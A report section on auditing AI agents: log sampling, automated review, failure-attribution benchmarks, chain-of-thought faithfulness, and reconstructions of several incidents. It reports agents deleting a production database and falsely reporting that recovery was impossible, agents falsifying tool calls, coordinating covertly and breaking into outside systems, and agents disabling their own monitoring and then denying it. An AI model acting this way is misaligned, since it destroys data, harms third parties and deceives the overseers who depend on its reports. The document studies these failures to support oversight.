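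A shared format would help an auditor combine logs from several vendors. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supply standard names for details such as an agent's identity and version, the model, the conversation and any error. Software records the messages and the instructions given to the model only if the deployer chooses. That default protects private data, but a company that never changes it may have a record of which agent ran and not of what the agent read.

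The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to a separate project in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Under earlier transition rules, existing products were to keep their current version of the conventions by default, so two products in the same company may use different names for the same detail. Shah and Kathrotia find that current tracing formats lack several things an auditor needs, including how trustworthy a source is, which constraints a summary left out and how often an agent has used an approval.

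A deployer can still use OpenTelemetry to collect and transport its records, and add its own fields for permissions, rules and approvals. It should check whether its monitoring software keeps every record. Such software often stores only a sample. This is enough to show that a service has slowed down, but it could easily omit the week's only change of bank details. Records of payments and register changes need to be exempt from sampling.

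## Reading the record: sampling, automated review and finding the fault

A complete record is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Suppose the manufacturer runs copies of its accounts-payable agent at several sites, and in one month they complete 80 payment runs of 125 tool calls each. The log then contains 10,000 actions, which would take a clerk about 167 hours to read at one minute per action. The manufacturer can have people read part of the log, have software or a language model read all of it, or do both.

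### What a random sample can catch

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions broke a rule. If a reviewer checks *n* actions at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰

| Actions reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of ten violations | Average number seen | Chance of seeing a violation that happened only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 2% |
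| 500 | 40% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 1 | 10% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 2.6 | 26% |

A reviewer who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation must read more than a quarter of the log, and will still miss most of the violations. To have the same chance of finding a single misdirected payment, the reviewer must read 9,500 entries.

A sample of 200 with no violations is also weak reassurance. It is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 150 violations in this log, by the binomial test that Cho and Sun apply to release rules.

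Random samples are better at revealing faults that recur. If the agent breaks a rule ten times every month and the reviewer checks 200 actions each month, the reviewer has a more than 95 per cent chance of having seen a violation after 15 months. By then the agent will have broken the rule about 150 times, which might be tolerable for misfiled invoices but not for fraud. The main advantage of random sampling is that nobody has to guess correctly where the faults are.

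### Reviewing every irreversible action

Irreversible actions are obvious candidates for closer review. They made up 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data, and the same share of this log would be 80 actions, one payment per run. A clerk could check all 80 faster than a random sample of 200 and would see every wrong payment, but might not recognise that it was wrong.

The clerk would not see the edit to the supplier register that caused the misdirected payment of €18,000, because anyone can reverse such an edit in seconds. The clerk also would not see the agent open confidential files it didn't need, or retry an edit that a policy check had blocked. Omissions are even harder to catch, because if the agent never reports a disputed invoice, there may be no entry to review. If the agent splits one invoice into two payments to stay under a ceiling, the clerk will see both payments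 but may approve each separately.

A sample weighted by risk covers more of these cases. Suppose the log contains 80 payments, 20 changes to bank details and 9,900 other actions, and the manufacturer can carry out 200 reviews. It reviews every payment and every change to bank details, plus a random sample of 100 other actions. If four of the ten violations are payments, three are changes to bank details and three are elsewhere, the reviewers see the first seven, compared with an average of 0.2 violations in a random sample of 200 from the whole log. They have a 3 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the other three.

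The random part still matters, because the risk weights may be wrong. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) advises auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities. Here the sample contains 100 of the 9,900 actions in the supposedly safe group, so one violation in the sample would suggest about 99 in the group. That estimate would be very rough, but a good reason to look further. Dayos has a reviewer check a cross-section of records biweekly but has not published how it selects them.

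### Alerts and false alarms

Software can check all 10,000 actions against any rule that depends only on recorded fields, such as the second-employee rule for changes of bank details, so these rules need no sampling.

Other failures break no written rule. An agent may stop before finishing a task, report no error and write a polite closing message. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested ways of finding these silent failures in 660 simulated customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. Their best single monitor measured how far the model's internal activity departed from its activity in successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed run as more suspicious 79 per cent of the time. Counting steps did so 72 per cent of the time, and a monitor based on the text of the run 55 per cent,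 little better than chance. A deployer that rents its model from a laboratory usually can't see the internal activity, so it may have to start with the step count.

Even the best monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If it is set to flag 10 per cent of good runs, a quarter of its alerts are real when 5 per cent of runs fail, but only 6 per cent are real when 1 per cent fail. These figures imply that it catches about 63 per cent of failures. In 10,000 runs with ten failures, it would therefore flag about six of the failures and 999 good runs.

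Naagarajan and Streif propose using the monitor to rank runs for human review. People who read the thousand or so flagged runs would find about six failures, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain one. A manufacturer that has time for only 50 reviews would start at the top of the list. Naagarajan and Streif also want the alerts kept in the audit trail, since someone could otherwise use a cheap monitor to find failed runs and quietly drop them.

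### Language models as first readers

A language model can read every run and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but its accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), Mohammadi copied correct runs from a simulated support desk and planted one fault in each copy. Some faults changed a step but left the final reply unchanged. A mid-sized model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean originals at the same rate, because their requests and replies were identical, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When given the steps and told to check each one, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

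The support desk was simple and its faults were unambiguous, so real logs will be harder to review. The test is still useful to a deployer, which can plant faults in copies of its own clean runs. It should then compare how often the reviewing model flags the copies and the originals, because a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Agreement between two reviewers can also mislead. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a rule-based check with a language model on 1,917 runs, with each judging whether the record supported the agent's answer. They agreed 77.6 per cent of the time. But the rule accepted only 20.9 per cent of answers and the model 6.4 per cent, and two independent reviewers with those acceptance rates would agree about 75 per cent of the time by chance. A company that uses agreement to decide whether a model can replace its human reviewers should also account for chance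 agreement.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After learning that a run failed, a reviewer still has to find where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test for this, called Who&When. It uses 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

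The researchers had language models read each log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for each task named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Reading everything at once was best for finding the agent, and going step by step was generally best for the step. Accuracy on the step fell to almost zero in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

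*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task. A reviewer has to find each of the 841 errors in 148 logs of research and programming agents and name its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, got both the location and the type right only 11 per cent of the time.

Results have since improved a great deal. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model turns the log into a map of what each agent received and passed on, and another follows the links backwards from the failure, checking each against the original log. Using this method, Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 55.2 per cent of Who&When's shorter logs and the right agent in 71.2 per cent. The same model found the step in 46.4 per cent when it read the raw log, so most of the progress since 2025 appears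 to come from better models.

Faults in long logs remain difficult to find. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, compared methods on both parts of Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Their own method starts from the final result and traces back through the hand-offs and repeated details that led to it.

| Logs | Average length | Best exact-step result in the original 2025 test | Best exact-step result in 2026 | Source of the 2026 result |
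|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 9 steps | 25.5% | 55.2% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 52 steps | 13.8% | 36.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 156 steps | None | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |

The reviewing model that achieved the 36.2 per cent had the correct answer to the agent's task, but an auditor often does not. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.5 per cent without the answer, on a test portion of the same logs. The paper also explains the common mistake of blaming a step that comes too late. In one run, the agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the wrong click. An auditor who starts from an error message should therefore work backwards from it.

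On TRAIL, the best result comes from Deepchecks, a company that evaluates AI systems. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had GPT-5.4 assess each step separately and the run as a whole. Of the errors it reported, 61.6 per cent in the research logs and 63.8 per cent in the programming logs were correct in both location and type. When the same model read each log in one go, the figures were 14.6 and 1.4 per cent. These percentages cover only reported errors, so a reviewer could score well and still miss many errors.

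Tools that locate faults in agent logs score highest on faults that researchers have planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures. It found the exact step for 90.9 per cent of planted errors, but for only 27 and 37 per cent of errors in two sets of naturally occurring failures. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent logs with planted errors out of its tests because results on them were close to the maximum. A deployer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of 90 per cent accuracy without knowing how the faults got into the logs.

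### Failures without a single decisive step

The tests rely on each failure having one decisive step, but many don't. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 runs, or 11.1 per cent, had such an action. In the others the agent had given up, and the label marked the point where it stopped. On three sets of labelled failures from similar customer-service simulations, always naming the last step, without reading the record, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. When an agent has given up, the useful finding for an auditor is what it failed to do.

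Experts also find the judgement hard. The three who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their decisions. Madvil and colleagues found that TRAIL's annotators had blamed the tool for a malformed request at some steps and the model for the same mistake at others. Some of the remaining gap between models and human labels may therefore come from inconsistent labels.

Part of the gap is due to incomplete logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that reviewers located faults significantly better with the full execution record, and better still when they could replay the run. If the manufacturer had kept the invoices and settings, it could replay a payment run on a copy of its register with the bank connection switched off.

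### The agent's written reasoning

Many logs include the model's written reasoning about what to do next. If the agent wrote "the supplier has confirmed the new account" before changing the register, that statement may not be the reason for the change, though an auditor could easily take it as such.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced it. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily honest.

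A model could use those hints without writing out any reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research group METR used hints that took more effort to apply, and the models then nearly always showed how they had used them. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than one that saw only its actions and answers. The exact rates may differ for the newer models that deployers now use. The results are consistent if written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to do the work, and less when a small cue is enough to change a decision.

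An auditor should therefore read the reasoning for leads and base conclusions on recorded actions. For example, in one research run that Madvil and colleagues examined, a user wanted airflow figures for two products from a video, and the agent answered "1325, 1250". No tool had returned either number, and several of the agent's attempts to scroll down a page had failed. Human annotators marked the answer as invented. Yet the automated reviewer wrote, in a comment on an earlier step, that the agent had "responsibly provided approximate values" based on community recollections. The check that compared the answer with the tool results gave it the lowest possible score for evidence.

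The manufacturer can treat "the supplier has confirmed" in the same way. The auditor can check the record for a telephone call or an email. If it contains neither, the claim is unsupported, whatever led the model to write it. Investigators of real incidents face the same problem with much larger logs.

### Reviewers who share the agent's blind spots

A reviewing model may make the same mistake as the agent, particularly if both are the same model. For example, if an agent accepts a forged letterhead as proof of identity, the reviewer may accept it too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided a related problem in *CatchBench* by using a different model for the audit. Their test labelled a permission as excessive only when two models agreed, so either of those models, if used as the auditor, would have been bound to find every such permission.

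*AgentLTL* also used a reviewer that was not one of the agents under test. This is sensible, but Zhao and colleagues warn that even models from different companies may agree because they share preferences. Fixed rules are a more independent check where they apply, since a rule that requires a telephone call applies regardless of the letterhead. For everything else, people need to review a random sample of the runs that the model has passed, because reading only the runs it flags would not show them what it misses.

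The manufacturer also can't assume that a reviewing model will be as accurate on its agent as it was on someone else's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that a reviewer's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. The paper proposes correcting the reviewer's results only where human checks cover the new agent's runs, and reporting a range otherwise. The method is supported by proofs under stated assumptions but has not yet been tried with live reviewing models.

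### The cost of expert time

The experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 failed runs, or 27 minutes each. A company with 20 failed runs a month could manage that, but one with 2,000 would need more than five full-time reviewers.

A shortlist of steps can reduce the work of reading a log. On one set of natural failures, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the fault in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for three random steps. Those logs averaged only nine steps, so the shortlist was about a third of a typical log. The program also learns from labelled failures, which a company with a new agent won't have. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it found 49 per cent of planted errors, about the same as always choosing the last step.

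Luo and colleagues' method needs no such training. On the 156-step logs, it used about 22,000 tokens per run and was more accurate than a model that read step by step, which used as many as 950,000. It still missed the exact step in more than three quarters of cases, and only 36 per cent of its answers were within five steps of the right one. An expert could start from its suggestion but would often still have to read much of the log.

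## Reconstructing what agents did after an incident

Fault-finding benchmarks provide logs that are ready to analyse and already labelled with the correct answer. After a real incident, part of the record may be missing, held by another company or altered by the agents. Three incidents have left enough public evidence to compare: a coding agent's deletion of a database in July 2025, and two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in June and July 2026.

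### Replit: a deleted database and a false report of the damage

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. Replit also hosted the app's database of business executives' contact details. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a press report quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

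Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had directions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It still deleted the production database, which held the live data. The instructions required Lemkin to approve every change, but the agent's permissions let it delete live data without asking.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself and asked the agent about recovery. It wrongly replied that a rollback (restoring an earlier version) was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the press report in the university blog says that Replit was able to recover it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding a database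 that he could still restore.

The main public record is the chat between Lemkin and the agent, which Lemkin saved and posted online, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit ran the database, so it would have held any server logs. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The public evidence does not show why the agent ran the commands, or whether it looked for backups before reporting that there were none.

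Repairing the damage could also have destroyed evidence. The rollback feature reverses database changes and the AI's conversation context along with the code, according to a description quoted by The Stack. An organisation in Lemkin's position should therefore copy the conversation and logs elsewhere before restoring anything.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollbacks and add a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most because it prevents the agent from accessing live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

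### Hugging Face: 1,200 agents and a partly altered record

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program by using one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared an internal service and found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through it.

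Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

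OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Its researchers told METR that models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. On 4 July, heavy use by agents took down the shared service, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the service on 6 July and approved a restart on 7 July. It later acknowledged that a team had seen message board activity in late May, but that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board on 6 July.

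Agents were exchanging messages again within a day of the restart. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

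Each company held a different part of the evidence. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its side. OpenAI had the agents' messages and their transcripts, which included their written reasoning, but replacing the service had erased the messages from before 6 July. METR saw only one transcript from that period.

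For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The wider selection matters because transcripts chosen for signs of an attack cannot show what share of agents joined it. METR's final report puts the share at more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board.

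METR also checked how complete the new set was by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had sent each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90 per cent of it.

| METR's finding | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and many transcripts have gaps |
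| Most agents that joined wanted information about how the test was scored | Reasons expressed in 100 transcripts | An AI model assigned the reasons, and METR had no time to check them carefully |
| About 7 per cent of transcripts contain tool calls that agents had falsified | 96 transcripts with clear signs of it | More skilful falsification might have left no sign |
| Agents rarely wrote about hiding from people | AI scans of the transcripts | The scans could have missed stronger examples |

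The falsified tool calls that METR found were small, obvious tests, but they matter for audit trail design because the transcript showed one command while the system had run another. Signing that transcript entry would have preserved a false statement. Investigators can compare the transcript with a record made outside the agent's reach, such as Hugging Face's.

Some uncertainty remained about the agents' motives. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR examined, 97 expressed interest in the scoring software and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the analysis model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent, but METR thinks the two are often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them.

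The agents were also mistaken about the scoring. They had worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the specified weakness, but wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had.

These findings come from written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced a model. Investigators can test a suspected motive by running the same model again with one detail changed, such as telling it that nobody will check the transcript. METR could not do this with the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

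Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so, do most of the reading. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis model did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR caught this error but expects it missed others. It also judges that people could not have done the work unaided in the time available.

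OpenAI also controlled the scope of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which could have let them alter the message records before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

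METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says no unexplained removal was important to its conclusions. METR also says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgements during drafting, but it stands by its findings. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

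METR does not know why a large share of the agents in the attack, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents.

### Medicare: twelve weeks from breach to notice

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent was supposed to use published statistics. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, it ran on an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

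The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November.

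| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

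OpenAI discovered its agent's June breach of a Medicare portal while reviewing billions of earlier runs after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed a warning to a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

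Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

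Two months later, OpenAI could use its records to reconstruct the agent's task and much of what it did. Services Australia couldn't read those records itself and at first had only a short email offering a briefing and supporting evidence. It could confirm that the weakness existed by testing its own server.

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its statement of 28 September, as Gibson relays it, includes credentials among the things the agent retrieved. It is unclear from the published accounts whether OpenAI found new evidence or described the same evidence differently. Both times, OpenAI reported that the agent did not access individual patients' records. That is reassuring, but it also depends on OpenAI's review, so Services Australia would need to check it against its own server logs.

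The same review found that agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system belonging to Victoria's health department. OpenAI could not determine how much of the information the agents should have been able to see, because this depended on the Victorian agency's access policy. Even a full record of the agents' actions would not settle this without a record of that policy.

### What an agent's own statement is worth

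In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off automatic alerts (TechSpot, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails*, 2026). OpenAI did not rank these among its most severe incidents (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). The cause is still unknown (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

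OpenAI needed other evidence to show that the agent's denial was false. An investigator who had only interviewed the agent would have recorded that nothing had happened.

The Replit agent made the opposite kind of mistake when it said that a rollback could not restore the deleted data. It did admit the deletion accurately, and when Lemkin pressed it, it wrote that it had "panicked". Investigators can confirm the deletion from the database. But people often explain such mistakes by saying they panicked, and a language model can produce the word whether or not it describes anything that happened inside the model. An accurate admission is also no reason to trust the next answer, since this agent admitted the deletion and was still wrong about the rollback.

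An auditor can treat an agent's statement, like its written reasoning, as a lead to check against the record. A deployer should be especially careful with statements that would stop an investigation, such as "no changes made" or "recovery is impossible".

### How these incidents became public

These cases are not a representative sample. Lemkin had a large audience and posted his screenshots. Hugging Face detected an attack on its own systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search old runs. The Australian timeline is unusually detailed because a senator requested the documents. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

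An organisation that keeps poor logs may never discover an incident, and one that does discover it may have no reason to publish. The logs in public cases are therefore probably better than usual. Public cases also mostly leave out incidents that a permission check or an attentive reviewer prevented, so they can't be used to estimate how often such controls work.

OpenAI's two break-ins happened during internal training and testing, with some safeguards missing or switched off, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary business agents. They are more useful as examples of how a control can fail and which records help afterwards.

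### Four stages at which control failed

A deployer can fix the causes of an incident more precisely if it looks separately at the choice of task, the agent's permissions, the record of the agent's actions, and what people did with that record.

| Stage | Replit | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task selection | The agent kept working on a project with live data during a freeze | Many tasks were impossible, and some agents could run for days | A model without full safeguards received an open-ended research task |
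| Permissions | The agent could delete live data | A shared service let supposedly isolated agents communicate and reach the internet | The agent could reach outside systems during training and testing |
| Recording | The public evidence is mostly a chat, and a rollback can reverse the chat's context | Transcripts had gaps and some false entries; a repair erased earlier messages | The record supported a later reconstruction, but OpenAI's account of it changed |
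| Reading or reporting | The agent misreported the options for recovery | Early signs did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response | OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the breach and about four more to report it |

All three incidents involved access that the agent did not need for its task. It is harder to judge whether the tasks were well chosen, especially in the Medicare case. The risk there came from giving a question about spending on skin medicines to a model that had fewer safeguards and could reach outside systems. Someone who scored only the question's subject would have placed it in the lowest tier. IMDA's factors would have captured some of this risk, since they include external systems and autonomy. They do not include the chance that a task is impossible, and METR found that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. A deployer could reduce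 that risk by giving an agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish.

The Hugging Face attack shows why better logging can be the wrong remedy. OpenAI already had evidence of the message boards, but that evidence did not reach the people who could have connected it with the July outage. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. A company that only deploys agents has little control over the model's alignment, so permissions and the handling of warnings deserve more of its attention.

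### What an audit trail could have changed

At Replit, an audit trail could only have explained the deletion, because the data may already be gone by the time such a command is logged. A reliable list of backups, kept where the agent could not change it, would have shortened the time Lemkin thought he had lost everything. Separate databases would have prevented the loss of live data.

OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face attack if the right people had read the earlier records and acted on them. Axios quotes OpenAI as conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But reading the records would not have been enough. OpenAI did investigate the outage, fix one weakness and replace the service, and agents set up new message boards almost immediately. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to stop the agents from communicating through the service at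 all, or keep the evaluations paused. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

Alerts from the message board could have shortened the attack once it had begun. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board the day before they entered the company's production systems. A monitor that searched for shared credentials might have given OpenAI most of a day to react.

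Nobody read the log until August, so it could not have prevented the Medicare breach. A live alert might have, because the agent had already tried to obtain non-public data elsewhere before it turned to the Medicare portal. Even without an alert, a weekly review of attempts to get past access controls could have cut the first delay from as much as 54 days to about seven. A preliminary warning the next day would have removed most of the second delay. Neither step would have undone the breach, but together they could have allowed Services Australia to close the weakness about eleven weeks sooner.

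After agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, one of them denied what it had done. A separate record of changes to the monitoring settings, with an alert that the agents couldn't switch off, would have shortened the time without full monitoring and made the denial easy to refute. It would not have explained why the agent made the denial.

The manufacturer can practise a reconstruction before an incident. It could pick one old payment and ask an employee who had no part in it to work out what happened without questioning the agent. The exercise would show whether the logs are readable, whether the vendor will release the ones it holds, and how long the work takes. The manufacturer should also decide who can suspend the agent, who copies the logs before anyone restores a system, and who receives warnings from outside, such as a supplier's call about a missing payment.

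## How task selection and audit trails compare with other controls on agents

Task selection takes effect before an agent starts work, and an audit trail is mostly useful after the agent has acted. Deployers have six other kinds of control: permission limits, testing with a staged rollout, automatic checks at run time, human approval, outside audits, and liability or insurance. The manufacturer can compare them by asking how each would affect the same fraud.

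Suppose a fraudster emails the invoice inbox from an address that differs from a real supplier's by one letter and asks for future payments to go to a new account. The accounts-payable agent still has its original four tools. It edits the supplier register on Tuesday and pays €18,000 into the new account on Thursday.

Task selection would have kept this decision away from the agent, because the manufacturer had used its scoring to assign changes of bank details to a person. But fraudsters were deceiving accounts clerks with such emails long before companies used agents, so giving the job to a clerk helps only if the clerk does something the agent didn't, such as calling the number on file. The audit trail would show the email, the edit and the payment. The manufacturer can restore the old account in time if someone reads the trail on Wednesday, but the money has probably gone if nobody reads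 it until the supplier complains.

| Control | When it acts | What it catches best | Evidence it needs | Main cost, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task selection | Before deployment | Work too risky for an agent | Risk scores and error rates | Lost savings, for the deployer |
| Identity and permission limits | At each call | Actions outside the agent's authority | An up-to-date list of agents, owners and rights | Upkeep, for the deployer's IT staff |
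| Testing and staged rollout | Before release and in early use | Common faults, and attacks that testers think of | Realistic test cases and early logs | Testers' time, for the deployer or vendor; delay, for later users |
| Run-time checks | Just before or during an action | Breaches of rules that software can apply | Written rules and reliable data | Engineering, for the deployer; false alarms, for staff and suppliers |
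| Human approval | Just before an action | Errors that a person can recognise | The proposed action and an independent source | Reviewers' time, for the deployer |
| Audit trail | When someone reads it | Causes, repeated faults and missing rules | A complete, trustworthy record | Storage and reading time, for the deployer |
| Outside audit or certification | At intervals | Controls that exist only on paper | Logs, policies and access to staff | Fees and staff time, for the audited company |
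| Liability and insurance | Mostly after harm | Nothing directly, but they give companies a reason to take care | Proof of the cause, the loss and the precautions | Premiums and uninsured losses, for whoever the law or contract makes responsible |

### Identities and permissions

With a permission limit, the register, the bank or another system refuses any call the agent has no right to make. If the agent can only read the register, the forged email can't get it to change an entry, even if nobody recognises the forgery. The limit has to cover every way the agent could cause the same result. If the agent can't edit the register but can pay any account number printed on an invoice, it could still send the money to the fraudster, so the payment tool should accept only accounts in the register.

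Such limits work only if systems can distinguish an agent from the person it works for, which is another reason to give every agent its own identity. IMDA also wants one central system to issue and track these identities, so that the company can find unused agents and withdraw their access. An agent's permissions should cover only what the task needs, expire after a set time or session, and not pass to another agent.

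The rule against giving an agent more authority than its user would stop the fraud if Clerk A had started the payment run, but not if the head of purchasing had, because the head of purchasing can edit the register and Clerk A can't. The user's permissions are therefore an upper limit, and the agent should usually have fewer.

IMDA notes that existing identity systems typically grant fixed permissions and assume a single individual behind each account. This makes them difficult to use for an agent that serves several clerks with different rights, or that creates further agents to do parts of a job.

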